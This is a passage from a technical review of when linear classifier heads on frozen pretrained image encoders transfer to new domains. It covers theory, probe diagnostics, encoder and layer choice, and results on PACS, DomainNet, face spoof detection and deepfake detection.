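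Their experiments suggest that matching support matters much more for the worst classifier than for an ordinary one. They trained linear heads on a ResNet-18 encoder using PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To imitate the worst case, they added target images with wrong labels to the source data. Training the encoder with an extra term that encourages matching support then brought target performance close to source performance. In a more realistic test without the wrong labels, the same kind of term raised average accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.7%.

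Ruan and colleagues also trained a small network on top of a frozen CLIP ResNet-50, with and without such a term, and fitted linear heads to its output. Over five DomainBed datasets, the term changed target accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.0 points. They chose the settings by target accuracy, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

### What is impossible without knowledge of the target

Source data alone is not enough to design an encoder that meets these conditions. Ruan and colleagues compare any encoder chosen using only source data with a constant encoder, which outputs the same features for every input, so a head on it can only predict the most common source class. They prove that whenever the chosen encoder does better than the constant one on some target domain outside the source's support, it does worse on many other target domains.

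The proof constructs such a domain from an input that never occurs in the source and for which the head predicts something other than the most common source class. This input makes up 90% of the target examples and has the most common source class as its true label. The other 10% are source examples. The head is wrong at least 90% of the time, while the constant prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time. The covariate-shift assumption allows this because it only restricts the labels of inputs that the domains share, so an input missing from the source can have any label.

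The result does not imply that such domains are common, but it supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's point that every domain generalization method has to assume something about the new domain. When Ruan and colleagues left the target domain out of the encoder's training data in another PACS experiment, the worst-case log-likelihood, for which zero is perfect, fell from −0.8 to −4.2. A pretrained encoder has to get information about the new domain from its pretraining data, which the next section covers.

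*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a head that is optimal in every domain exists if and only if the features keep all the information that the input contains about its label-relevant part. If the encoder has discarded some of that information, any head that is optimal on the training domains will do arbitrarily badly on some target domains.

### Why distant domains can share a head

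Source and target features often lie far apart, and heads transfer anyway, although matching support suggests that the features should overlap. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found this in *Connect, Not Collapse* with contrastive pretraining, such as MoCo, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of an image and different features to random pairs. They pretrained on unlabelled images from both domains. On DomainNet, a classifier could tell from the features which of two domains an image came from with about 8% error, compared with 14% after domain-adversarial training and under 5% for CLIP features. Yet the contrastive networks were about as accurate on the target as the domain-adversarial ones, or better.

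Pretraining crops images heavily and changes their colours, so a small crop of a clock photograph may resemble a crop of a clock sketch or of a butterfly photograph. HaoChen and colleagues base their explanation on these alterations and describe their effect with a positive-pair graph, whose nodes are all possible images. The weight of the link between two images is the probability that pretraining presents them as a positive pair, meaning two altered copies of the same original.

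Suppose we have a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly, but only the sketches have labels. The clock photograph's links might have the following weights, as shares of their total. The numbers are invented, and the other three images follow the same pattern.

| Linked to | Share of weight | Squared distance in feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.80 | 0 |
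| Butterfly photograph | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| Clock sketch | 0.06 | 1.48 |
| Butterfly sketch | 0.02 | 1.56 |

HaoChen and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss for which the best features are known exactly. With enough features, the inner product of two images' features equals the weight of their link, up to a common scale. The last column gives the squared distance between two images, which is 0.80 + 0.80 minus twice their link weight. The clock photograph is closer to the butterfly photograph than to the clock sketch, so the images group by domain rather than by class.

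A head can be built from the sketches by using the clock sketch's features minus the butterfly sketch's features as its weight vector. Its score for a photograph is the photograph's inner product with the clock sketch minus its inner product with the butterfly sketch. The score is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 for the clock photograph and 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04 for the butterfly photograph, so the head classifies both correctly. Both sketches are far from both photographs, but the prediction depends only on which sketch has the stronger link to the photograph.

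### The relative expansion condition

The general theorem by HaoChen and colleagues replaces the four images with clusters, one for each class in each domain. The expansion from a set A to a set B is the share of A's link weight that goes to B:

φ(A, B) = w(A, B) / w(A)

Let T_i and S_i be the target and source clusters of class i. Let ρ be the smallest share of link weight that any target image has with the source cluster of its own class, and let α be the largest share that any image has outside its own cluster. The relative expansion condition is that, for a sufficiently large constant c such as 8,

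- ρ is at least c times the share that any target image has with the source cluster of a different class, and
- ρ ≥ cα².

The links between domains can be very weak. If images have at most 1% of their link weight outside their own cluster, then α² = 0.0001, and the condition requires ρ to be at least 0.08%. The bound on target error is

error ≲ r / (α²γ⁴) × exp(−Ω(ργ²/α²)),

where r is the number of classes and γ measures how well connected each cluster is internally. The bound becomes small when ρ is well above α², so in practice the links must be somewhat stronger than the minimum. A second theorem, with a weaker bound, needs the condition to hold only on average over each cluster.

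The condition compares links between domains only with other links between domains. Cai and colleagues had earlier required a photograph of a dog to have stronger links to sketches of dogs than to photographs of cats. The clock example fails that requirement, since 0.06 is less than 0.12. HaoChen and colleagues point out that heads transfer from photographs to sketches when the classes are dog and cat, and also from dogs to cats when the classes are photograph and sketch. The older requirement cannot hold in both cases, because the second case reverses the inequality. The new condition can, because it only requires the links that change both the animal and the style to be the weakest.

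Shen and colleagues estimated these links on real images by training classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart, assuming that groups with strong links are harder to separate. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% for the same class in different domains and 25.1% when both class and domain differed, a small difference in the direction the theory requires. The error was 32.9% for different classes in the same domain, so DomainNet appears to violate the older requirement. On Living-17, the errors for these three comparisons, in the same order, were 36.6%, 19.6% and 21.4%.

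Ratios of the estimated links explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy over DomainNet's pairs of domains. When Shen and colleagues selected pretraining images to make the links less favourable, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This is good evidence that the links affect accuracy rather than just correlate with it. However, they fine-tuned the networks in these accuracy experiments after pretraining, so the results do not measure how well a head on frozen features transfers.

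### The head matters as well as the features

HaoChen and colleagues tested frozen features and found that transfer depended heavily on how they fitted the head. Their theorem concerns a head whose weight vector for each class is the average of that class's source features, multiplied by Σ^(t−1). Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the feature vectors z of unlabelled data, and t is a whole number. The theorem does not cover logistic regression.

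With t = 1, this is a plain class-mean head, like the one in the clock example. Larger values of t help because real encoders have too few features to store every link exactly. Multiplying by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot, and these tend to be more reliable. In terms of the graph, the head predicts the source class where a random walk of t links from the target image is more likely to end. If t is too large, the walk's endpoint barely depends on where it started, so the theorem limits t to ρ/(8α²).

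They pretrained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled source and target images and fitted three heads on the source labels. Target accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Head on the same frozen features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class means (t = 1) | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Class means multiplied by Σ (t = 2) | 72.0 | 65.1 |

The class-mean head was less accurate than logistic regression on the source, but 13 to 16 points more accurate on the target. The features therefore contained a transferable rule that logistic regression did not find, much as the max-margin head missed the weights (1, 0.3). HaoChen and colleagues trained the logistic head without weight decay, so the lack of regularisation may explain part of the gap. A later section on fitting the head covers regularisation.

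### How the two theorems fit together

In the clock example, photographs and sketches have different feature vectors, so their supports do not match. The theorem of Ruan and colleagues implies that some classifier that is perfect on sketches fails on photographs, while the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues implies that the class-mean head succeeds on them. Both results can hold because the first theorem covers every classifier with the lowest source risk, and the second covers only the class-mean head.

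The transfer theorem is also consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to encoders chosen from source data alone. HaoChen and colleagues train their encoder on unlabelled images from both domains. They also assume that labels follow the links in the graph. This assumption rules out the construction in the impossibility proof, which gives an unseen input whatever label makes the head wrong.

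A linear head on a frozen encoder can therefore work even when source and target features form separate clusters, if the target classes are arranged relative to each other as the source classes are. For an encoder pretrained on general data, the theorem applies only if that data included images like those in the target domain. Even then, nobody can check the theorem's condition directly, because it concerns the links between all possible images.

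### Accuracy when class means move

The positions of the class means can be measured, at least when labels are available. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, define the shift of class c as

δ_c = μ_c − μ'_c,

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the class in the pretraining data and μ'_c is its mean in the new domain. They trained a ResNet-34 contrastively on CIFAR-10 and built a class-mean head from the clean images. Their target domains came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the average length of δ_c grew.

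The pattern also appeared with a different encoder when the centres of ten clusters replaced the labelled class means. The analysis still used labels to match the clusters to classes and to measure the shifted means, so it is not a way to predict accuracy from unlabelled data.

The evidence from PACS is less consistent. The average shift was 3.4 for photographs, 4.7 for art paintings, 5.5 for cartoons and 7.7 for sketches. In two-class tasks, the accuracy of a linear head on contrastive features fell as the shift grew, from 81.5% on photographs to 66.4% on sketches. With all seven classes, the head was more accurate on cartoons (50.0%) than on art paintings (25.1%), although cartoons had the larger shift.

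The length of a shift is a coarse measure because it ignores direction. In the dog-and-cat example, moving both source classes by (0, 3) would not change any score of the head with weights (1, 0). Moving them half as far, by (−1.5, 0), would put the dog class on the wrong side of the boundary. Shift length may track accuracy more closely under corruption, because greater severity tends to push features further in a similar direction.

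Alvandi and Rezaei's theory does not explain their result well. The shift enters their bound as the difference δ_a − δ_b between two classes, which is zero when all classes move together, but the experiment measures average length. The bound also subtracts the shift term, so a larger shift would appear to lower the loss, which contradicts their interpretation. The CIFAR-10-C measurements are therefore better treated as an empirical finding about one kind of shift.

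### What high probe accuracy does not establish

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear head can be accurate even when the encoder has not organized its features around the property being predicted. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to infer that organization and, from it, that the head will transfer. With enough random nonlinear features, a linear function of them can approximate almost any smooth property of the input. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network with random weights allowed nearly perfect linear prediction of two underlying factors once it had about 100 features.

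They contrast this with an orderly case that they call a linear world model. If g is the vector of factors that generated an image, such as the positions of objects, the features then have the form

z = Ag + μ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with g and has little variance compared with Ag. They propose three diagnostics:

- **Reverse predictivity** is the share of the features' variance that a linear function of the factors can predict.
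- **Spectral concentration** measures whether the directions in which the features vary most are linear functions of the factors.
- **Transfer** measures whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another.

Reverse predictivity can differ from ordinary probe accuracy. Suppose, for example, that an encoder outputs two factors exactly, along with 98 unrelated features of the same variance. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, but they account for only 2% of the total variance of the output.

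Real encoders fell between the two extremes. For DINOv3, a linear probe on generated scenes explained 88% of the variance in object positions, while the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the features. When the same network had random weights, the positions explained 2% of the variance in its features. These diagnostics can rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors when scores are low, but they cannot prove that one exists.

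Transfer is the most relevant of these measures for a head that has to work in a new domain, because a property can account for little of the variance and still transfer. In the simulation, a random network with 1,024 features had a reverse predictivity of about 0.2, but a probe fitted to its features on the central range of factor values explained 89% of the variance outside that range.

To test transfer on DINOv3, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes of four people and two animals in two visual styles, one underwater and one set in the Wild West. Both styles used the same layout of positions. They fitted linear probes to predict the positions in one style and tested them in both. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true positions:

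| Encoder weights | Within a style | Across styles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Pretraining raised accuracy by about 0.4 in both columns, so its benefit held when the style changed. The pretrained probe still lost considerable accuracy across styles, which a test within one style would not have revealed. Part of the within-style advantage came from fitting all the probes with the same regularisation strength, which handicaps random features because they have less variance. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the strength by cross-validation, the within-style gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.22.

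The correlation of 0.65 also overstates how well a head would work if used unchanged, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, and Kutluozen and colleagues had subtracted each style's mean from its features. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the target-style data, the probes explained 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other.

Subtracting the means can make a large difference to a classifier. In the dog-and-cat example, it moves the target dog to (1.25, 0) and the target cat to (−1.25, 0), so the source head with weights (1, 0) classifies both correctly. The head's direction was already usable, and it failed only because its threshold was wrong for the target. Correcting the threshold this way requires unlabelled target examples.

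## Choosing the encoder

On Living-17, the advantage of linear probing over fine-tuning more than doubled when Kumar and colleagues replaced a MoCo-v2 encoder with a CLIP encoder. Both encoders were ResNet-50s, but they were trained on different images with different objectives, and only CLIP used captions. This comparison alone therefore can't show which of these differences made the features transfer better.

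### Separating the images from the captions

To isolate these differences, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images and these captions with CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the same images and their class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model had about the OOD accuracy that their ImageNet accuracy predicted, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Captions added no effective robustness when the images stayed the same. Reusing CLIP's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

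The second experiment used more varied images and removed most of the language. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This labeled only 11% of the images. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

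Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the number of images doesn't explain the robustness either. That leaves the variety of the images as the main cause. Captions may still help somewhat, since Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* that CLIP models still outperformed ordinary classifiers when both learned from more varied domains.

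CLIP's text-based zero-shot head classified 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. CLIP's developers searched the pretraining data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST. However, linear heads fitted on MNIST's training labels reached 99% with two of CLIP's vision transformers, so the features did separate the digits. Poor coverage in the pretraining data is therefore a reason to doubt a head that was not fitted on labels from the target domain, but it does not prove that the features lack the necessary information.

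### Has the encoder already seen the target domain?

Sketches are a new domain for a network trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. An encoder pretrained on web images has probably seen many sketches, so its accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on domains it has not seen.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. It contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. To measure the effect of such images, they defined the similarity s(t, x) of a test image t and a training image x as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features. They then deleted every LAION image x for which

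s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), with x′ ranging over ImageNet's training images,

held for some test image t. The remaining images are no closer to any test image than ImageNet's are.

In one study, researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images plus ImageNet, then deleted 8.3 million images that closely resembled ImageNet-Sketch test images. CLIP retrained from scratch on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% without the deletions. A model trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14%. Lookalikes of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over such a model.

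This procedure removes a sketch of a dog if the test set contains a similar one, but it leaves many other sketches in place. An overlapping team, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned set were still renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They therefore tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on 13,000 of them, and kept only images that it confidently classified as natural. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models that each learned from 57 million images:

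| Pretraining images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP pretrained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs would not remove it. The classifier's precision was 98%, so roughly a million of the "natural" images may be something else, and the 17.8% figure could be slightly too high.

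Kempf and colleagues studied the cases in between. They trained CLIP on photographs plus selected parts of DomainNet, with similar dataset sizes throughout, and tested it on sketches of a fixed set of classes:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
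| Other styles, and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Other styles helped even without any sketches, but the model remained 14 points below one that had seen sketches of the tested classes. The drop to 28.1% plausibly occurred because all DomainNet classes were possible answers in the test, so a model that had seen sketches of only some of them could learn to assign every sketch to one of those. Sketches of classes that were not possible answers avoided this problem and helped.

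Kempf and colleagues suggest that this also explains why pruning had only a mild effect in the 2023 study. That model's pretraining data still included many sketches of other things, as in the fourth row, so it could combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about the tested classes from photographs. This largely failed on Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of very simple drawings, where a model scored 50.7% on classes whose drawings were in its pretraining data and 1.7% on the others.

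The objection therefore largely holds for styles, but mostly fails for copies of individual test images. An encoder's accuracy on sketches is good evidence of how it will do on a target domain of sketches, but weak evidence of how it will do on images from a new kind of microscope. These experiments all used zero-shot heads, so they do not measure how much accuracy a head fitted on source labels would have lost.

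### Training objective and size

Among encoders pretrained on web images, the training objective affects which details the features retain. DINOv3 was trained without captions, mainly by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. The technical report *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates encoders by fitting a linear head that labels each small patch of an image. On ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, compared with 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 38.9 for PE-Core, which were both trained on captions. Captions seldom describe where an object's edges are, which may explain the gap.

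Accuracy on whole images can hide such differences. Adding a method that keeps patch features consistent during training raised DINOv3's ADE20k score from 50.3 to 55.7 but left its linear accuracy on ImageNet at about 88%. A short further stage of training on larger images also barely changed the ImageNet result, but on ObjectNet, accuracy with the same kind of head improved at high resolutions and fell slightly at low ones.

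In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) compared 24 frozen encoders on distinguishing real faces from attacks that show the camera a printed photograph or a replayed video. They fitted a linear head on one of four datasets and tested it on all four, which differ in cameras, lighting and types of attack. The error below averages the share of attacks accepted and the share of real faces rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

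| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | Error on the same dataset (%) | Error on other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.09 | 12.6 | 31.6 |
| InternViT-6B | 5.54 | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.30 | 10.6 | 34.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.63 | 10.5 | 38.7 |
| DINOv2-giant | 1.14 | 8.4 | 39.7 |
| DINOv3-base | 0.09 | 9.4 | 41.1 |
| DINOv3-giant | 0.84 | 5.7 | 41.8 |
| InternViT-300M | 0.30 | 23.9 | 47.7 |
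| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 0.66 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

InternViT-6B made almost no errors on the dataset it was fitted on, but CLIP ViT-B/32 did equally well on other datasets with about a sixtieth of the parameters. The 0.4-point difference between them there is negligible, given that InternViT-6B's error ranged from 15% to 50% across pairs of datasets. Size helped within the InternViT family, whose two models both received larger images than the other encoders. In the CLIP family, larger encoders did better on the dataset they were fitted on but worse on others. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that B/32's features are less sensitive to the change of dataset because it divides the image into larger patches.

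Even the best encoder had an error above 30% on new datasets, far too high for a security system. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) tested 30 encoders on the same datasets and also found high error for nearly all of them. The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks, because Lorenz and colleagues used the same learning rate for every encoder. Features on a small numerical scale need larger weights, and a head may not reach them in a fixed number of training steps.

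### Unseen deepfake generators

Delibaşoğlu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, fitted linear heads on three frozen encoders to separate real faces from fake ones. The training fakes were mostly entire faces made by older generators, with some face swaps. The test sets contained fakes from other sources. FreqNet, a specialised detector that looks for traces of image generation in the frequency spectrum, served as one of the baselines. Accuracies are in percent:

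| Model | Source test set | MidJourney | WhichFaceIsReal | CollabDiff | StyleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 90.9 | 99.1 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| DINOv3 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 53.2 | 31.9 |
| C-RADIOv4-H | 83.8 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 57.7 | 64.0 |
| FreqNet | 98.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 26.1 |

C-RADIOv4-H, which NVIDIA trained to reproduce the features of several other encoders, was the least accurate on the source domain and the most accurate on StyleCLIP. But only about 26% of the StyleCLIP test images are fake, so a detector that labeled every image real would have been about 74% accurate, more than any model in the table.

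The low scores on CollabDiff and StyleCLIP are likely due at least partly to the real images in these sets, which measured only about 90 by 120 pixels and lost fine detail when enlarged. DINOv3's head detected over 99% of the fakes in both sets but also called most of the real images fake. This could happen if the head's scores ranked real and fake images fairly well but its threshold was wrong. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the threshold or the ranking was at fault. The heads failed on these images, but the experiment does not show how much of the failure is due to the new generators.

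### Specialised or general encoders

An encoder pretrained on one field covers that field better, but its training data is often less varied. One example from face spoofing detection favours general encoders. FSFM-FAS, a network pretrained on faces and fine-tuned to detect spoofs, had an error of 4.2% on the dataset it was fine-tuned on but 37.3% on others, where it did worse than the frozen CLIP ViT-B/32. Full fine-tuning may have caused some of that loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

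The hematology study described earlier supports specialising the encoder. Linear heads transferred better after a general encoder was trained further on blood cells, even cells from a different scanner. The original pretraining data had not included blood cells, whereas general encoders are pretrained on plenty of faces.

In deepfake detection, the evidence is mixed on whether general encoders or specialised detectors work better, and the studies compare whole detectors rather than encoders alone. *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a linear head on the general encoder PE-Core, fitted on carefully selected images, beat specialised detectors on unseen domains, and attributes much of the result to the selection. For video, *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 88.5% for a linear head on V-JEPA2, a general video encoder, against 89.8% for the best specialised detector.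 The head's score ranged from 63% to 100% depending on the generator. *TwinD* (2026) describes a detector trained for the task that averaged 95.6% over 17 unseen generators and never fell below 88.8%. The best earlier detector averaged 20.8 points lower.

Specialised pretraining seems most useful when the general pretraining data contained little from the field. If it contained plenty, choosing a specialised encoder requires evidence that it performs better on new domains.

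### Features that reveal the hospital

Pathology encoders learn from scanned slides of stained tissue, and their features retain differences between hospitals' stains and scanners. For example, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, discussed earlier, shows slides grouping by medical centre. Lorenz and colleagues saw InternViT's features for faces group by dataset in a similar way.

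A worked example shows when this harms a linear head. Suppose one feature t is +1 or −1 and matches the true label (+1 for cancer, −1 for healthy) on 90% of slides. Another feature h is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, and matches the label on a share a of the training slides. If the classes are equally common and the two features are independent within each class, logistic regression with unlimited data gives

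log [p(cancer) / p(healthy)] = t × ln(0.9/0.1) + h × ln(a/(1 − a)).

Now take a new hospital whose scans look like those of hospital A, and where half the slides show cancer:

| Share a | Weight on t | Weight on h | Source accuracy | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 50% |

In the last row, the hospital signal affects the head's output more than the tissue signal does, so the head labels every slide from the new hospital as cancer. The features are the same in all three rows, so a visible hospital signature is a risk mainly when the hospital also predicts the label in the training data. With Shen and colleagues' contrastive encoders, heads transfer well even though a classifier can recognise the domain from the features.

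### Choosing without access to the pretraining data

Developers often don't publish their pretraining data, but the features may offer a hint about its variety. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, studied 16 CLIP encoders with high effective robustness on the ImageNet variants. In most of them, a few features had far larger values than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, computed for each image as

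(1/d) × Σ ((z_i − μ)/σ)⁴

and then averaged over images. Here d is the number of features, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one image's features. Normally distributed features give a value of about 3. Non-robust models were close to 3, and most of the robust ones were well above it.

This is only a weak test. CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet had no such outliers but kept some of their robustness, so a low value does not rule an encoder out. Rotating the features also changes their kurtosis, but does not change what a linear head can compute. Crabbé and colleagues add that none of the models is clearly more robust when YFCC replaces ImageNet as the source domain.

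Direct tests on the user's own data are more informative:

1. **Shortlist different kinds of encoder.** Include one trained on captions, one trained on images alone and, if available, one specialised to the field. Try a small version as well as a large one, and check that each encoder accepts images at the resolution that the target domain will supply.
2. **Use recent or private images for testing.** Images made after the encoder's release cannot have been in its pretraining data. Similar images may have been, which is harmless if the target domain will also resemble them.
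3. **Hold out whole domains.** Fit a head for each encoder on some hospitals, cameras or generators and test it on the others. Tune the regularisation separately for each encoder, using source data only. Accuracy within the source domain is a poor substitute. In one audit of blood-cell encoders, the best one in-domain ranked tenth elsewhere.
4. **Look for domain signatures.** Fit a second linear head that predicts the hospital or camera from the features. If it succeeds, check whether the hospital or camera also predicts the label in the training data.
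5. **Compare the worst held-out domains as well as the averages.** If two encoders are about equal, the smaller one is cheaper to run. If every encoder does badly on the same domain, the next things to vary are the layer that supplies the features and the way the head is fitted.

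## Choosing which layer to read

A linear head can take its features from any layer of the encoder. Most people use the last layer, as did nearly all the experiments described so far. But pretraining fits the last layers most closely to its own task, so they may lack information that this task doesn't need.

### How late layers specialise

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes an extreme case. In networks trained on small image datasets, the early layers made the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, the "tunnel", only compressed the features further. In most experiments, linear heads fitted on classes from another dataset performed best at the last layer before the tunnel. A network that only has to tell ten classes apart can reduce an image to little more than its resemblance to each class, which discards much of the information that separates other classes.

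Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, examined how common this is. They trained 64 networks and fitted heads at every layer on eight other datasets. They mainly measured how much of the best layer's accuracy the penultimate layer retains, so a network with 80% accuracy at its best layer and 60% at the penultimate layer retains 75%. Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and only four retained 95% or more. Training on more classes, higher-resolution images, or randomly cropped and flipped images weakened the effect. Of eight widely used ImageNet encoders, most had no tunnel and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Severe compression is therefore mainly a risk with narrowly trained encoders.

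### Pretraining-to-task shift and source-to-target shift

Both studies trained and tested the head on labelled examples from the same dataset, so the shift was between the encoder's pretraining data and the new task. When a head is moved to a new hospital or camera, the shift that matters is between the source domain, where the head was trained, and the target domain, where it is used.

Suppose an encoder was pretrained only on everyday photographs, and someone fits a head on X-rays from hospital A. If the head is tested on new X-rays from hospital A, there is a large pretraining-to-task shift but no source-to-target shift. If it is tested on X-rays from hospital B, there are both. The best layer can differ between these tests, because a layer that encodes a lot of detail about X-rays may also encode a lot about hospital A's scanner. Papers use "OOD" for both kinds of shift, so the reader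 has to check which data the head was fitted on.

### The parts of a transformer block

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. Many models add a classification token, which gathers information about the whole image. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module first mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, read features at eight places in every block of a transformer with 86 million parameters:

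| Place | Content | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| LN1 | Normalised block input | 768 |
| MHA | Output of the attention module | 768 |
| RC1 | Block input plus MHA | 768 |
| LN2 | Normalised RC1 | 768 |
| FC1 | Linear expansion of LN2 | 3,072 |
| Act | FC1 after a nonlinear function | 3,072 |
| FC2 | Linear compression of Act | 768 |
| RC2 | RC1 plus FC2, the block output | 768 |

"The last layer" usually means RC2 of the final block. Some of the other positions are redundant for a linear head. FC1 is a linear function of LN2, so a linear head on LN2 can reproduce any linear head on FC1. Likewise, a linear head on Act can reproduce any linear head on FC2. A linear head on Act can also compute functions that one on LN2 or FC1 cannot, because Act follows a nonlinear step.

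### Intermediate-layer classifiers

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested earlier layers under source-to-target shift. They call a linear head on an earlier layer an intermediate-layer classifier. Their shifts included:

- spurious features, in Waterbirds, in two datasets of celebrity faces (CelebA and MultiCelebA) and in handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label only in training;
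- noise, blur and other corruptions of CIFAR images;
- changes of style, in ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, silhouettes and images with conflicting cues.

The encoders were mostly ResNets and vision transformers that other researchers had already trained on the source data. Uselis and Oh froze them and fitted heads at each layer, either on the source data alone or on labelled data from the target side. For the three datasets below, the target-side data were held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for ResNets:

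| Dataset | Source labels, last layer | Source labels, best earlier layer | Balanced labels, last layer | Balanced labels, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With balanced labels, the last layer is nearly as good as the best earlier one, so its features still separate the classes in every group. It falls far behind only when the head has to learn the rule from source labels, which again shows that separable features may not transfer. On the coloured digits, however, an earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 points ahead of the last even with plentiful target labels, which suggests that the last layer had lost information about the digit's shape. For a vision transformer, the gap was 1.1 points.

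Earlier layers also helped when target labels were scarce. With at most 3% of the balanced data, the gains were 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. With heads fitted on source data, the gains under the other shifts were smaller, at 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10, about 2 on silhouettes and conflicting cues, 0.9 on ImageNet-A and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

Uselis and Oh call the results with source-fitted heads "zero-shot", but they used target labels to choose the layer, learning rate and regularisation. For Waterbirds and the face datasets, they chose by accuracy on the labelled held-out set, and for the digits and corrupted CIFAR images, they used half of the target test set. For the ImageNet variants, they chose the layer on the same images that gave the final score. Picking the best of several layers this way could alone produce gains as small as 0.3 or 0.9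 points. The 16.8-point gap on the digits also comes from a comparison with the layer chosen on the test set.

In their experiments, source accuracy generally rose with depth and peaked at or near the last layer, so it would not have led them to the same layers. Someone with only source validation data would usually have chosen the last layer and got the accuracies in the first column of the table. Always using the second-to-last layer of the ResNets would have done better on every dataset whose layers they compared, but that rule comes from looking at target accuracy.

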